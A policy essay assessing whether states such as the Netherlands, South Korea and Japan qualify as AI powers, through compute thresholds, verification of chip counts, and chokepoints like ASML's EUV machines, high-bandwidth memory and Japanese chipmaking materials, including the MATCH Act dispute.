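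The largest single site is a better sign of whether a state could host one very large training run. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If a site had to have at least a tenth of the largest site's capacity, Horinger wouldn't qualify China. A state with few chips overall could qualify by hosting one huge foreign-owned campus, which is why this rule would appeal to the Gulf states. Developers can also link several smaller sites, so the American rule adds linked data centres together.

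### Could an agency verify the figures?

Chip designers' sales records would give an agency a good starting point. The five companies that Epoch AI tracks account for the large majority of the world's AI compute, so a handful of declarations would cover most of it. Export licences are a poor substitute because approved chips may not have shipped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", and Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new licences.

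Sales records show who first bought a chip, but tracking it after that is much harder. In the Megaspeed audit, Nvidia found only 86,000 of the 136,000 chips, even though it had made them, knew the customer and was acting at the American government's request. Two of the eight data centre operators Nvidia said it had visited told reporters or officials that they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, but it hasn't said how many it found there.

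Electricity is a useful check on chip counts because running many chips takes a lot of it. One Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald calculates that these would need more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts in total. Inspectors can use a mismatch of that size as a starting point for inquiries, though it doesn't show where the servers went.

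American policymakers are also considering location verification, which helps regulators find out where a chip is. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) discusses a study of its costs and limits with one of the researchers. Location verification would help most with a count by location and less with the other two methods, because a chip's position doesn't reveal who owns it or who is using it over the internet.

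An agency could compare two independent estimates of a secretive state's computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries this for China. The first estimate adds up every known source of chips, and the second is inferred from the compute that Chinese models need for training and use. The second method doesn't depend on detecting smuggled chips, but it needs good guesses about how efficiently Chinese companies run their models.

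An agency could use these methods to confirm that the United States and China are far ahead of the rest. It could not reliably tell a state with 0.8% of the world's compute from one with 1.2%, at least without wide access to data centres. Governments would also want to overstate their compute, by declaring planned sites and idle chips, if it qualified them for a seat, and to declare as little as possible if it brought only inspections. The safest rule would count only chips that inspectors had seen installed and running.

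## Does control of a chip chokepoint qualify a state? The case of the Netherlands

The Netherlands has no frontier AI company and hosts only a small part of the world's AI chips, so it would fail both the company test and the compute test. Its claim depends entirely on ASML, the Dutch company that makes every EUV lithography machine. That claim is strong if the coalition wants to control who makes advanced chips, but much weaker if it needs a member able to refuse the United States.

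### When a chokepoint gives a government power

A monopoly lets a firm charge high prices. It gives the firm's government power over other states only under some demanding conditions:

1. The customer can't find or build a substitute soon enough to matter.
2. The government can tell the firm whom to supply, and knows what the firm is doing.
3. No other state can stop the firm by cutting off its parts, software or patents.
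4. The state can bear retaliation for longer than the customer can manage without the product.

Most of this list comes from *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan's study of how American and Dutch officials bargained over ASML. Dylan treats the third condition as part of the fourth, since a stronger state can retaliate inside the chip supply chain, by withholding parts, or outside it, through finance and defence. This list separates them because a company might replace its foreign parts in about ten years, while a small country's need for a military ally is much harder to change.

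The second condition is needed because, as Liu and Turobov found, neither a company's headquarters nor its place of production establishes government control on its own. In San Diego, for example, Cymer builds the light source for EUV machines, but its owner, ASML, has its headquarters in the Netherlands. The Dutch government regulates ASML, and the American government has authority over the factory.

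### Why only one company makes EUV machines

A lithography machine can print finer patterns on the silicon disc when it uses light with a shorter wavelength. ASML's older "immersion" machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

EUV light is extremely hard to produce. Inside the machine, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of tin a second, striking each one twice and heating it to about 220,000°C. Air and glass absorb the light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors made of hundreds of layers, each nanometres thick. The light source alone has more than 450,000 components.

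The Dutch monopoly is due in large part to American decisions. In Dylan's account, Congress cut funding for EUV research in 1996, and the chipmaker Intel set up a consortium to continue the work. ASML and the German optics company Zeiss started their own consortium in 1998, and the two groups merged a year later. Trade tensions with Japan kept out Nikon and Canon, which would have been ASML's natural competitors. ASML received a licence to make EUV machines, then bought the leading American lithography company, Silicon Valley Group, which also held one. After that, no other lithography company had access to the American patents.

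The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs also helped create ASML in 1984, and government subsidies paid for about half of its research in the early years.

Estimates of the cost of developing EUV run to tens of billions of dollars. Chips printed with it first went on sale in 2019, about twenty years after the consortia merged. Knowing that the method works should save a competitor starting today some time, but it would still need suppliers for thousands of parts that nobody else makes. The best-known alternative, which Canon has pursued for years, stamps the pattern onto the disc instead of printing it with light. Nobody has yet made a stamp that keeps such tiny features without wearing out.

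So the first condition holds comfortably for EUV machines. It holds less well for immersion machines, because Nikon makes them too.

### How soon a refusal would hurt

A refusal to sell EUV machines would take time to have an effect. ASML makes around 70 of them a year, and a chip factory could keep using the ones it already has, but it would lose the ability to expand. AI chips already in data centres would be unaffected, though they would go out of date within a few years.

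A refusal to service machines would hurt sooner. ASML stations engineers at its customers' factories, and they learn some repairs, such as replacing the wiring around the nozzle of the light source, only through experience. A reasonable guess is that a factory could manage alone for weeks or months, but this is hard to judge from outside because it depends on the factory's spare parts and how much its own staff have learned.

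Servicing also gives the Netherlands some control over machines that ASML sold years ago. According to the Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), which argues for tighter controls, China has imported hundreds of immersion machines that need constant servicing by ASML. If a coalition caught a state running a forbidden chip factory, withdrawing ASML's engineers would probably work faster than any ban on new equipment.

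The Netherlands could use its control of this chokepoint much more precisely against China than against the United States. Chinese chipmakers run their own factories, so ASML can refuse to sell to them without hurting many others. But American AI companies get most of their chips from TSMC in Taiwan. To deny them the benefit of EUV machines, the Netherlands would have to stop supplying TSMC, which would also hurt TSMC's other customers, including Dutch companies.

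### Parts from Germany and the United States

ASML cannot build an EUV machine without German suppliers. Zeiss is the only company that makes the mirrors, and Trumpf makes the laser that hits tin droplets to produce the EUV light. If supplying something irreplaceable is enough to make a state an AI power, Germany's claim is nearly as good as the Dutch one.

Germany would find its position harder to use, however. Only ASML builds machines that need Zeiss's EUV mirrors, so refusing to supply ASML would end that business at once. EU law also lets most goods with both civil and military uses move freely between member states, so the German government has no routine export licence to withhold from a Dutch customer. Germany's importance is therefore indirect, and it matters most to the decision on whether the EU should hold a seat.

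The American contribution is larger, and Washington faces fewer restraints on using it. ASML makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. The light source comes from San Diego, and tools for finding defects come from HMI, a subsidiary in San Jose. ASML's largest research site outside Europe is in Connecticut. ASML's machines also contain chips that American companies designed with American software. The third condition therefore fails with respect to the United States.

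Two American export rules give the US government legal authority over machines assembled in Veldhoven with these parts. Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made product normally needs an American export licence only if American content exceeds a certain share of its value, but the US government can lower that share to zero for a particular product. The foreign direct product rule covers goods that foreign companies make using American technology or software, even if the goods contain no American parts.

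### How the Dutch came to restrict exports

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. The Dutch government has controlled these exports since 2019, after pressure from the first Trump administration, and has withheld the licences. Later disputes were about immersion machines, which can make chips down to the 7-nanometre generation, a few generations behind the most advanced.

The rules distinguish between models by overlay, meaning how far a new layer of circuitry may be out of line with the layer beneath it. A lower number means a better machine. Dylan gives the sequence:

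| Date | Who acted | What changed for sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Controls on 11 types of American chipmaking equipment |
| January 2023 | Both governments | An unpublished deal to limit Dutch sales of immersion machines |
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Licences for immersion machines with overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less |
| October 2023 | United States | Licences for machines between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres with any American content, if meant for advanced chips |
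| January 2024 | Netherlands | Withdrawal of some licences it had granted in September 2023 |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Its own licences for machines between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres |
| December 2024 | United States | Controls on re-exporting ASML machines from other countries |

In September 2024, the Netherlands regained the licensing decision for the older machines by adopting the American policy. Once it imposed its own controls on them, the American rule no longer applied.

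Events in 2023 are also the best evidence on whether the Dutch government controls ASML. The government clearly has legal power over the company's exports, since it granted and then withdrew licences. It also worked closely with ASML, and the two sometimes negotiated with the Americans together. But the licences of September 2023 let ASML keep shipping until January, and the company reportedly sent 21 immersion machines to China in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's immersion sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023.

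The scale of these sales surprised the Dutch government. Mark Rutte, then prime minister, reportedly reprimanded ASML's chief executive in person. A coalition relying on Dutch licences would therefore want ASML to report each shipment directly to the coalition's inspectors, rather than assume that the government already knows.

### What former officials say about Dutch leverage

In November 2022 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said the United States could not simply impose controls, "because the Americans need us too". Dylan interviewed senior former officials from both countries to find out whether this was true.

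At first glance, the evidence suggests that the Netherlands had leverage. The American controls of October 2022 hurt American equipment makers, and a senior US official publicly called them a "down payment" meant to show allies that Washington would share the cost. The controls also addressed a Dutch complaint that American tools were helping Chinese factories make up for the lack of EUV machines. The Dutch rules came months after the January deal, and ASML kept selling for months after that.

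Most of this evidence is weaker than it first appears. Former officials said that the United States would have adopted the October controls only if it expected them to slow Chinese chipmaking, and that the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance. One American said "the Netherlands was doing this because the United States was forcing them to". Washington could have used the foreign direct product rule from the start, and another official called the rule a "pistol on the table".

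The former American officials said they held back mainly because the Biden administration wanted to cooperate with allies rather than coerce them, and because some officials feared that foreign companies would design American parts out of their products. None mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation. Several said afterwards that they should have pushed harder.

These former officials are explaining their own decisions with hindsight, so they may understate how much the Dutch constrained them. A bigger limitation is that the two governments were bargaining over immersion machines for China. The Dutch were trying to continue some sales and never tried to withhold EUV machines from anyone in order to change American policy. The case is good evidence that the Netherlands couldn't resist American pressure for long, but it doesn't directly show what a Dutch refusal to supply would achieve.

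Dylan thinks such a refusal would be "mutually assured destruction at best", which seems right. ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, most of it in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU, so stopping deliveries would immediately damage the Dutch economy. The United States could retaliate by cutting off parts for EUV machines or by using its much greater power in finance and defence. One interviewee said it was "hard to see the Dutch winning out" in a tit-for-tat exchange.

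### The MATCH Act

Congress is now considering whether to write this kind of pressure into law. Members of both houses introduced versions of the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains the bill partly as a response to inaction by the administration, which had not substantively updated the controls on chipmaking equipment since December 2024.

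The MATCH Act would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking equipment in China. If either country could not show progress by then, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to that country's companies through the foreign direct product rule, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. A national security waiver would allow more time. As introduced, the bill would have banned exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China and named five Chinese chip companies as restricted, Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reported.

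Its supporters want to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed to do this on 3 December. Negotiators had by then softened the ban on servicing, so that ASML could service restricted machines in China with American permission.

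A few days later the bill's timing was in doubt again. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had called the bill too broad and said it might slip to next year. Democratic control of both houses from January may not help the Dutch much, because the bill's sponsors include the party's Senate leader, and Gallego expects enough support for further limits on China's access to chip technology.

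The Dutch government has fought the bill hard. By June, its ministers had travelled to Washington twice in a short period to discuss it (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). The foreign ministry called measures that reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners" (quoted in Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). In December, the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) called this "unusually coordinated".

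ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, made a similar argument, saying that limits on sales would push Chinese companies to build their own machines faster. This is probably true, but ASML has an interest in saying it, and a customer that cannot buy EUV machines already has a strong reason to develop them. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, and estimates of the sales at risk run as high as $9 billion, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to Darroch's *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (2026).

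In public, the Dutch have responded with visits, letters and appeals to other Europeans, and have not threatened to withhold EUV machines. That fits what the former officials told Dylan. But Congress softened the servicing rule and may yet delay the whole bill. It isn't clear that Dutch lobbying caused either, but the government keeps sending ministers, which suggests it has some influence.

### Is the Netherlands an AI power?

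The answer depends a good deal on whom the Dutch would be refusing.

| Condition | Against China | Against the United States |
|---|---|---|
| No substitute in time | Met for EUV machines, less so for immersion machines | Met for EUV machines |
| Authority over the firm | Mostly met, with gaps in information in 2023 | American law binds ASML as well |
| Independence from foreign parts | Met while Germany and the United States agree with the refusal | Not met |
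| Ability to bear retaliation | Easier with American support | Probably not met |

The case for counting the Netherlands as an AI power is that nobody makes leading chips without ASML's EUV machines, so any limit on making those chips depends on where the machines go.

The argument against counting the Netherlands is that it mostly carries out American choices. If Washington can decide where ASML sells, then a coalition that includes the United States already controls EUV machines, and a Dutch seat would give it nothing new. Britain has a similar problem with Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by an American company.

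American control over ASML is slow and incomplete. The deal of January 2023 took a year to work properly, and ASML shipped dozens of machines in the meantime. A less patient administration might use the foreign direct product rule on the first day. That rule can block a sale, but it doesn't let inspectors into the factory in Veldhoven, require the company to hand over its service records, or make Dutch engineers keep a foreign plant running. A coalition would need Dutch law for those tasks. If American officials used their power too often, ASML would also have more reason to replace its American parts, which some of those officials feared.

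The Dutch position is also stronger than Britain's with DeepMind. Google can run a finished model without British help, but nobody could keep building EUV machines for long without the people and factories in the Netherlands.

Enforcement is harder if the coalition's rules also bind the United States. If inspectors found an illegal training run in Texas, American control over ASML would not help enforce the rules, and the coalition would have to ask the Dutch to stop supplying the factories that make America's chips. Everything in the interviews suggests that the Dutch would not dare. So the Netherlands could help enforce an agreement against China or a smaller state, but probably not against its main ally.

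China might see a Dutch seat as just a second American vote. The MATCH Act dispute is some evidence against this, because the Dutch government has openly opposed Washington over sales to China. But it has usually ended up adopting the American controls, so China's suspicion would be reasonable.

*The Future's Not Set*, by guywj, accepts that ASML gave the Dutch almost no leverage and has attracted more American pressure. As a remedy, the essay suggests that middle powers pool what they have, including Dutch lithography, South Korean memory and Japanese equipment, to bargain for access to American frontier models. A group could bear retaliation better than any one member, but the essay admits that it could fall apart if the United States offered one member a better deal. The idea is plausible, but no such group has tried it yet.

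*Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, is more cautious. It recommends that a state keep its leverage inside an allied coalition and use it as a deterrent, not as a routine weapon. That advice suits a chokepoint like ASML, which the Dutch might be able to use only once.

On balance, the Netherlands counts as an AI power for any coalition that regulates chip production. A coalition led by the United States might get the Netherlands to comply without offering it a seat, but it would rely on the kind of coercion that produced the delays of 2023 and the quarrel of 2026. A coalition without the United States would need the Dutch even more, though it would also have to plan for ASML losing its supply of American parts.

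### A Dutch seat or a European one?

The Netherlands shares control of its trade policy with the EU. The EU negotiates tariffs and trade agreements for its members and keeps a common list of goods with both civil and military uses that need an export licence. But national governments grant or refuse the licences and can add items of their own, as the Dutch did with immersion machines. EU law also leaves national security to the member states.

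The Netherlands and the EU both joined Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on chips and minerals, in the same week of June 2026. The Netherlands hoped that joining would reassure Congress and make further limits on ASML unnecessary. The Commission signed on behalf of the EU, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Because both signed, they did not have to decide who represents European chipmaking. That decision would be harder to avoid in a treaty that assigns votes.

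Sjoerdsma says that "the Netherlands decides its own export control policy", yet he has sought help from Brussels because the MATCH Act would affect the whole EU. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, offers him limited support, saying that allies should agree on export controls through consultation.

A European seat would cover Zeiss and Trumpf as well as ASML, so the coalition would not need to decide separately whether Germany qualifies. The EU can also bear retaliation better than the Netherlands alone. Since 2023, a law called the Anti-Coercion Instrument has let it respond to economic pressure on one member with tariffs and other restrictions. But the EU has no comparable way to respond to American pressure over defence.

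The main objection to a purely European seat is that the Commission cannot order ASML to stop a shipment. The coalition might have to wait for 27 governments to agree on a decision that one Dutch minister can make. If the coalition gives seats to governments that can enforce its rules, the seat belongs to the Netherlands.

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization offers a workable model for dividing votes between the EU and its member states, which both belong to it. The EU votes on subjects that its members have handed over to it, and they vote for themselves on the rest. An AI body could give Europe a single vote and let the Netherlands cast it on chipmaking equipment and the EU cast it on trade measures. Germany and France would probably object to a smaller country voting for Europe on something so important. They could reasonably ask the Dutch to consult them first, especially since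 ASML's mirrors and lasers come from Germany, but the Dutch government issues ASML's export licences.

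## Do Japan and South Korea qualify?

Japan and South Korea qualify on only one test, control of a chokepoint. South Korea's claim, like the Dutch one, rests on a single product, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), although an American company also makes it. Japan's claim rests on many chemicals, films and machines that chip factories everywhere buy.

### Why AI processors need high-bandwidth memory

A modern AI processor calculates much faster than its memory can supply numbers. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's B300 performs up to 13.5 quadrillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, while its memory delivers 8 trillion bytes per second.

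13.5 quadrillion ÷ 8 trillion ≈ 1,700 operations per byte

To keep the processor busy, the software has to use each byte it fetches from memory about 1,700 times. That is feasible when a model reads a long prompt, because the chip handles many words at once. It is much harder when the model writes an answer. The model produces one piece of a word at a time, and the chip has to fetch much of the model from memory again for each piece, so memory speed limits how fast the model runs.

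HBM reduces the problem because thousands of tiny wires connect its stacks to the processor beside them. A video game graphics card was the first product to use it, in 2015, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*, and every major AI chip designer now relies on it.

AI chips can use other memory instead of HBM, but it is a poor substitute for much of their work. Huawei's Ascend 950, for example, comes in two versions with the same processor. The version with HBM moves 4 trillion bytes per second, while the other, which probably uses a cheaper type of memory, moves 1.6 trillion. Huawei intends the slower version mainly for processing prompts.

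### South Korea's share

Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives these shares of revenue for the three HBM makers:

| Company | Headquarters | Q2 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | South Korea | 64% | 58% | 50% |
| Samsung | South Korea | 15% | 21% | 33% |
| Micron | United States | 21% | 21% | 18% |
| Both South Korean companies | | 79% | 79% | 83% |

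SK Hynix's share fell 14 percentage points in a year, but Samsung's rose by more, so South Korea's combined share rose slightly. With the latest figures, the concentration index that Akimitsu used is about 3,900 when calculated by company and 7,200 when companies are grouped by the state where they are headquartered.

Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports that the research firm Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM revenue from regional export statistics, at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. The bank UBS expects Samsung to ship 41% of the world's HBM in 2027 and SK Hynix 39%, which would still leave South Korea with 80%.

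Micron, the obvious alternative, is headquartered in the United States but makes most of its advanced memory in Taiwan and Japan. It supplies nearly a fifth of HBM, but it will make very little of that in the United States until its first new factory in Idaho starts production, which is due to happen in 2027.

### The 2026 memory shortage

HBM is a special form of DRAM, the working memory in almost every computer. Le Monde Informatique's *Le chiffre d'affaires mondial de la DRAM bondit de 369 %* (2026) reports that world DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% more than a year earlier. The amount of memory shipped grew by only about 4% in the quarter, because factories could not produce much more even though buyers were offering far more money.

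SK Hynix told investors in October that it had in effect sold all the DRAM and HBM it could make through 2029. Customers were asking for more than twice what the company could supply (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Fourteen had signed long-term contracts, usually for five years and backed by deposits. Some were also accepting HBM stacks with fewer layers so they could equip more chips. Other customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's EUV machines, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

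This is good evidence that nobody could replace South Korean supply quickly. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) reports that most large new memory factories will not start production until 2028, and SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). But SK Hynix benefits when customers believe this, because they then sign long contracts.

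But the headline number overstates the squeeze on HBM in particular. HBM revenue nearly doubled over the year, while revenue from the DRAM in ordinary computers and servers rose sixfold. Memory makers can also move production between the two. When SK Hynix had trouble getting a customer to approve its newest HBM, it switched some capacity to ordinary DRAM, according to the market researcher TrendForce.

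If South Korea stopped selling HBM, Micron could convert some of its other DRAM production lines to make it, since it has about a fifth of the world DRAM market. But it would also need more stacking equipment and customer approval for each product. Even if Micron doubled its HBM output, world supply would be only about 36% of its former level.

### What happened when Huawei lost its supply

China has already lost legal access to South Korean HBM, which the United States included in its December 2024 restrictions on HBM sales to China. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers that month, before the rule took effect. By then, Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips.

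The stockpile delayed the damage by about two years. Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026, and estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips this year:

| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cheaper memory instead of HBM | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Together these chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of what Nvidia will produce. If Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The 1% estimate excludes chips with cheaper memory as well as those with foreign HBM, so losing South Korean supply would explain only part of the difference between the two percentages. Chips with foreign HBM provide roughly two-fifths of Huawei's computing power this year, which is a better measure of what it could lose.

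Chinese companies are catching up in memory faster than in processors. Nvidia has access to about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, but Epoch AI expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. By then the weakness of Huawei's processors will matter more. South Korea's leverage over China is therefore strongest now and will probably decline from about 2028.

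### Could Seoul refuse to supply?

South Korea can require licences for strategic exports, and Samsung and SK Hynix make most of their HBM there. But it was the United States that decided to cut off China's supply. South Korean memory factories use American equipment and software, so the United States could apply its foreign direct product rule to their output, as it could to ASML's.

Refusing the United States would be far harder. South Korea depends on American troops for its defence, and it would be refusing its most profitable customers. The four leading American chip designers took nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of 2025. SK Hynix alone made an operating profit of 83 trillion won ($62.8 billion) in the third quarter of 2026 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). That is roughly an eighth of South Korea's average quarterly GDP in 2025.

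South Korea also has factories that other governments could use against it. SK Hynix makes much of its ordinary DRAM in Wuxi, China, and Samsung makes much of its storage memory in Xi'an. Beijing could disrupt either plant, and Washington could stop both from modernising because they need American permission to bring in new equipment. In 2025 the Commerce Department announced the end of a standing permission and then replaced it with yearly approvals. Neither plant is needed to make HBM, but the companies would lose a great deal if the plants closed.

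South Korea easily meets one condition for chokepoint power, the lack of a quick substitute, but like the Netherlands it fails another, independence from the United States. The United States could block sales through coercion, as in the Dutch case, but inspectors would need Seoul's permission to count the memory stacks leaving a factory in Icheon.

### Japan's many positions

Liu and Turobov found that Japanese companies take part in many layers of the AI supply chain but supply relatively few items in each. None of these items is as prominent as HBM, but several are very hard to replace. The shares below are rough industry estimates from the first half of the 2020s.

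| Input | Japanese share | Suppliers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Photoresist, especially for EUV | About 90% | DuPont (United States), Dongjin Semichem (South Korea) |
| Silicon wafers | About half | GlobalWafers (Taiwan), Siltronic (Germany), SK Siltron (South Korea) |
| Coating and developing machines | About 90%, and nearly all for EUV | Semes (South Korea), Kingsemi (China), mostly for less advanced chips |
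| Insulating film for processor packages | More than 90% | Few for the most advanced packages |

Photoresist is a light-sensitive liquid that a coating machine spreads over the silicon disc, or wafer, before lithography. Afterwards, a developing machine washes away part of the resist, leaving a stencil for the next step. An EUV lithography machine is useless without these steps, so every factory that buys one from ASML also needs resist and a coating machine, usually from Japan. Tokyo Electron dominates the market for coating and developing machines, while JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and a few others make the resist.

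Ajinomoto, a food company, makes the insulating film that separates the layers of wiring in the base on which a finished processor sits. Switching to another film would mean retesting the whole package, which could crack or warp as the chip heats up.

Japan supplies many chipmaking inputs, which gives it a different kind of power from ASML's monopoly on EUV machines. Each input is cheaper and usually simpler to copy than an EUV machine, but a state trying to do without Japan would need substitutes for all of them before it could make advanced chips. Competition among Japanese companies does little to help such a state, because they all need export licences from the same government.

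Japan could also apply pressure in small steps, delaying one chemical while continuing to sell the rest. Some of its products are hard to stockpile, since photoresist goes bad within months. But inspectors would find these products harder to track than EUV machines, which are too large to hide easily. Photoresist travels in bottles, and the same bottle can be used to make phone chips or AI chips.

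### Japan's restrictions on South Korea in 2019

Suppliers rarely use this kind of power, so Japan's dispute with South Korea is unusually good evidence. On 4 July 2019, Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment of three materials to South Korea: photoresist for EUV, hydrogen fluoride (which etches and cleans silicon) and fluorinated polyimide (a film for flexible screens). Exporters had previously used general licences covering many shipments. A review could now take about 90 days. In August, Japan also removed South Korea from its list of trusted export destinations.

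Japan said it acted because of concerns about South Korea's export controls. The South Korean government saw the move as retaliation for 2018 court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War.

No major South Korean chip factory is known to have stopped for lack of materials after Japan's new export rule began, although South Korea looked highly vulnerable. Japan supplied more than 90% of South Korea's imports of photoresist and polyimide, and about 44% of its hydrogen fluoride. Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell to zero in August. The factories avoided a known stoppage partly because Japan approved its first shipment of EUV resist about five weeks after the rule began.

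South Korean companies adapted faster for some materials than for others. LG Display replaced Japanese liquid hydrogen fluoride within months. Soulbrain, a South Korean chemical company, had expanded its production of very pure liquid hydrogen fluoride by January 2020, and SK Materials began mass-producing hydrogen fluoride gas that June. By 2020, South Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan were worth about 86% less than in 2018.

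Replacing EUV resist was much harder. Samsung obtained some from Belgium, but the supplier was a joint venture of JSR, a Japanese company, so the source was not really independent of Japan. DuPont and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo expanded in South Korea, and Samsung reportedly began using a South Korean EUV resist in late 2022. Even so, Japan still supplied most of South Korea's imported photoresist after more than two years.

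Japan acted against South Korea in both markets on the same day, but lost most of one within about a year and kept most of the other. The difference seems to have been how hard each product was to make. South Korean companies already worked with hydrogen fluoride and mainly had to learn to purify it further. They also had unusual help from their government, which promised 7.8 trillion won over seven years for research into materials, parts and equipment.

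The case is less informative about a complete cutoff, because Japan kept granting licences. It is also weak evidence that such pressure wins concessions, because South Korea's change of government probably mattered more than the restrictions on hydrogen fluoride. South Koreans boycotted Japanese goods, and their government threatened to leave a military intelligence agreement with Japan. The dispute eased only in March 2023, when a new South Korean president proposed paying the victims from a domestic fund and Japan lifted the restrictions.

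### Japan's equipment controls in 2023

At talks in January 2023, Japan and the Netherlands agreed with the United States to tighten their export controls. Japan then added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list, including machines for cleaning wafers, depositing and etching thin layers, and coating wafers with EUV resist. The rules took effect on 23 July 2023, about six weeks before the corresponding Dutch ones.

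The regulation made exports easier for 42 trusted countries and territories and required individual licences for the rest. China was among the rest, so it faced the stricter procedure without being named or formally embargoed. Japan had shown that it could control a long list of products from many companies.

But it did not stop Chinese factories from buying older equipment. In early 2024, about half of Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment went to China, and China accounted for about 47% of Tokyo Electron's sales in one quarter. Some of these machines can help make fairly advanced chips, which is one reason the MATCH Act targets Japan as well as the Netherlands.

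Japan is also exposed to pressure from both superpowers. It relies on the United States for defence, and its chip equipment makers use American parts. China supplies many of the minerals Japanese industry needs. In January 2026, during a dispute over Taiwan, China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan's military users. A wider ban could hurt Japanese manufacturers long before Chinese chip factories ran short of machines.

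### AI models and data centres

South Korea is ahead of Japan in AI models but does not have a frontier AI company. According to Brookings, South Korea's science ministry reported eight notable models from the country in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Stanford HAI's earlier count was lower for all three countries, probably because Epoch AI's list has grown since. Four more South Korean models from the first half of 2026 joined the list, but Brookings judges that the country's models still fall short of the best American and Chinese ones.

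Japan has concentrated on robotics and industry. Its Noetra project, in which 44 companies and organisations have invested, is developing models that can interpret the physical world. These models could make Japanese factories more productive without bringing Japan near the frontier of general-purpose AI.

Noetra plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin processors. On paper, each can do eight or nine times as much arithmetic as an H100, so the cluster would equal about 230,000 H100s, or slightly more than 1% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. But it does not exist yet, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship a hundred times as much compute in 2026.

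South Korea has larger plans. In October 2025, Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to its government and companies over several years. If all of them were Blackwell chips, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, they would provide about 650,000 H100-equivalents. Either country might pass a threshold of 1% of world compute, but neither is close to 5%. Both would also still depend on American chips and on American permission to buy more.

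### Which state could an agreement least do without?

Over the next few years, South Korea would be harder to leave out of a chip-control agreement than Japan. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) goes almost entirely into AI chips, so counting HBM stacks helps inspectors estimate how many of those chips can be made. An Nvidia Blackwell processor uses eight stacks, so a million stacks can equip at most 125,000 processors. If South Korea stayed outside the agreement, inspectors would lose track of about four-fifths of HBM stacks, and South Korean companies could supply a chipmaker the agreement was meant to stop. The United States might prevent those sales, but it could not quickly replace the memory if South Korea stopped supplying members.

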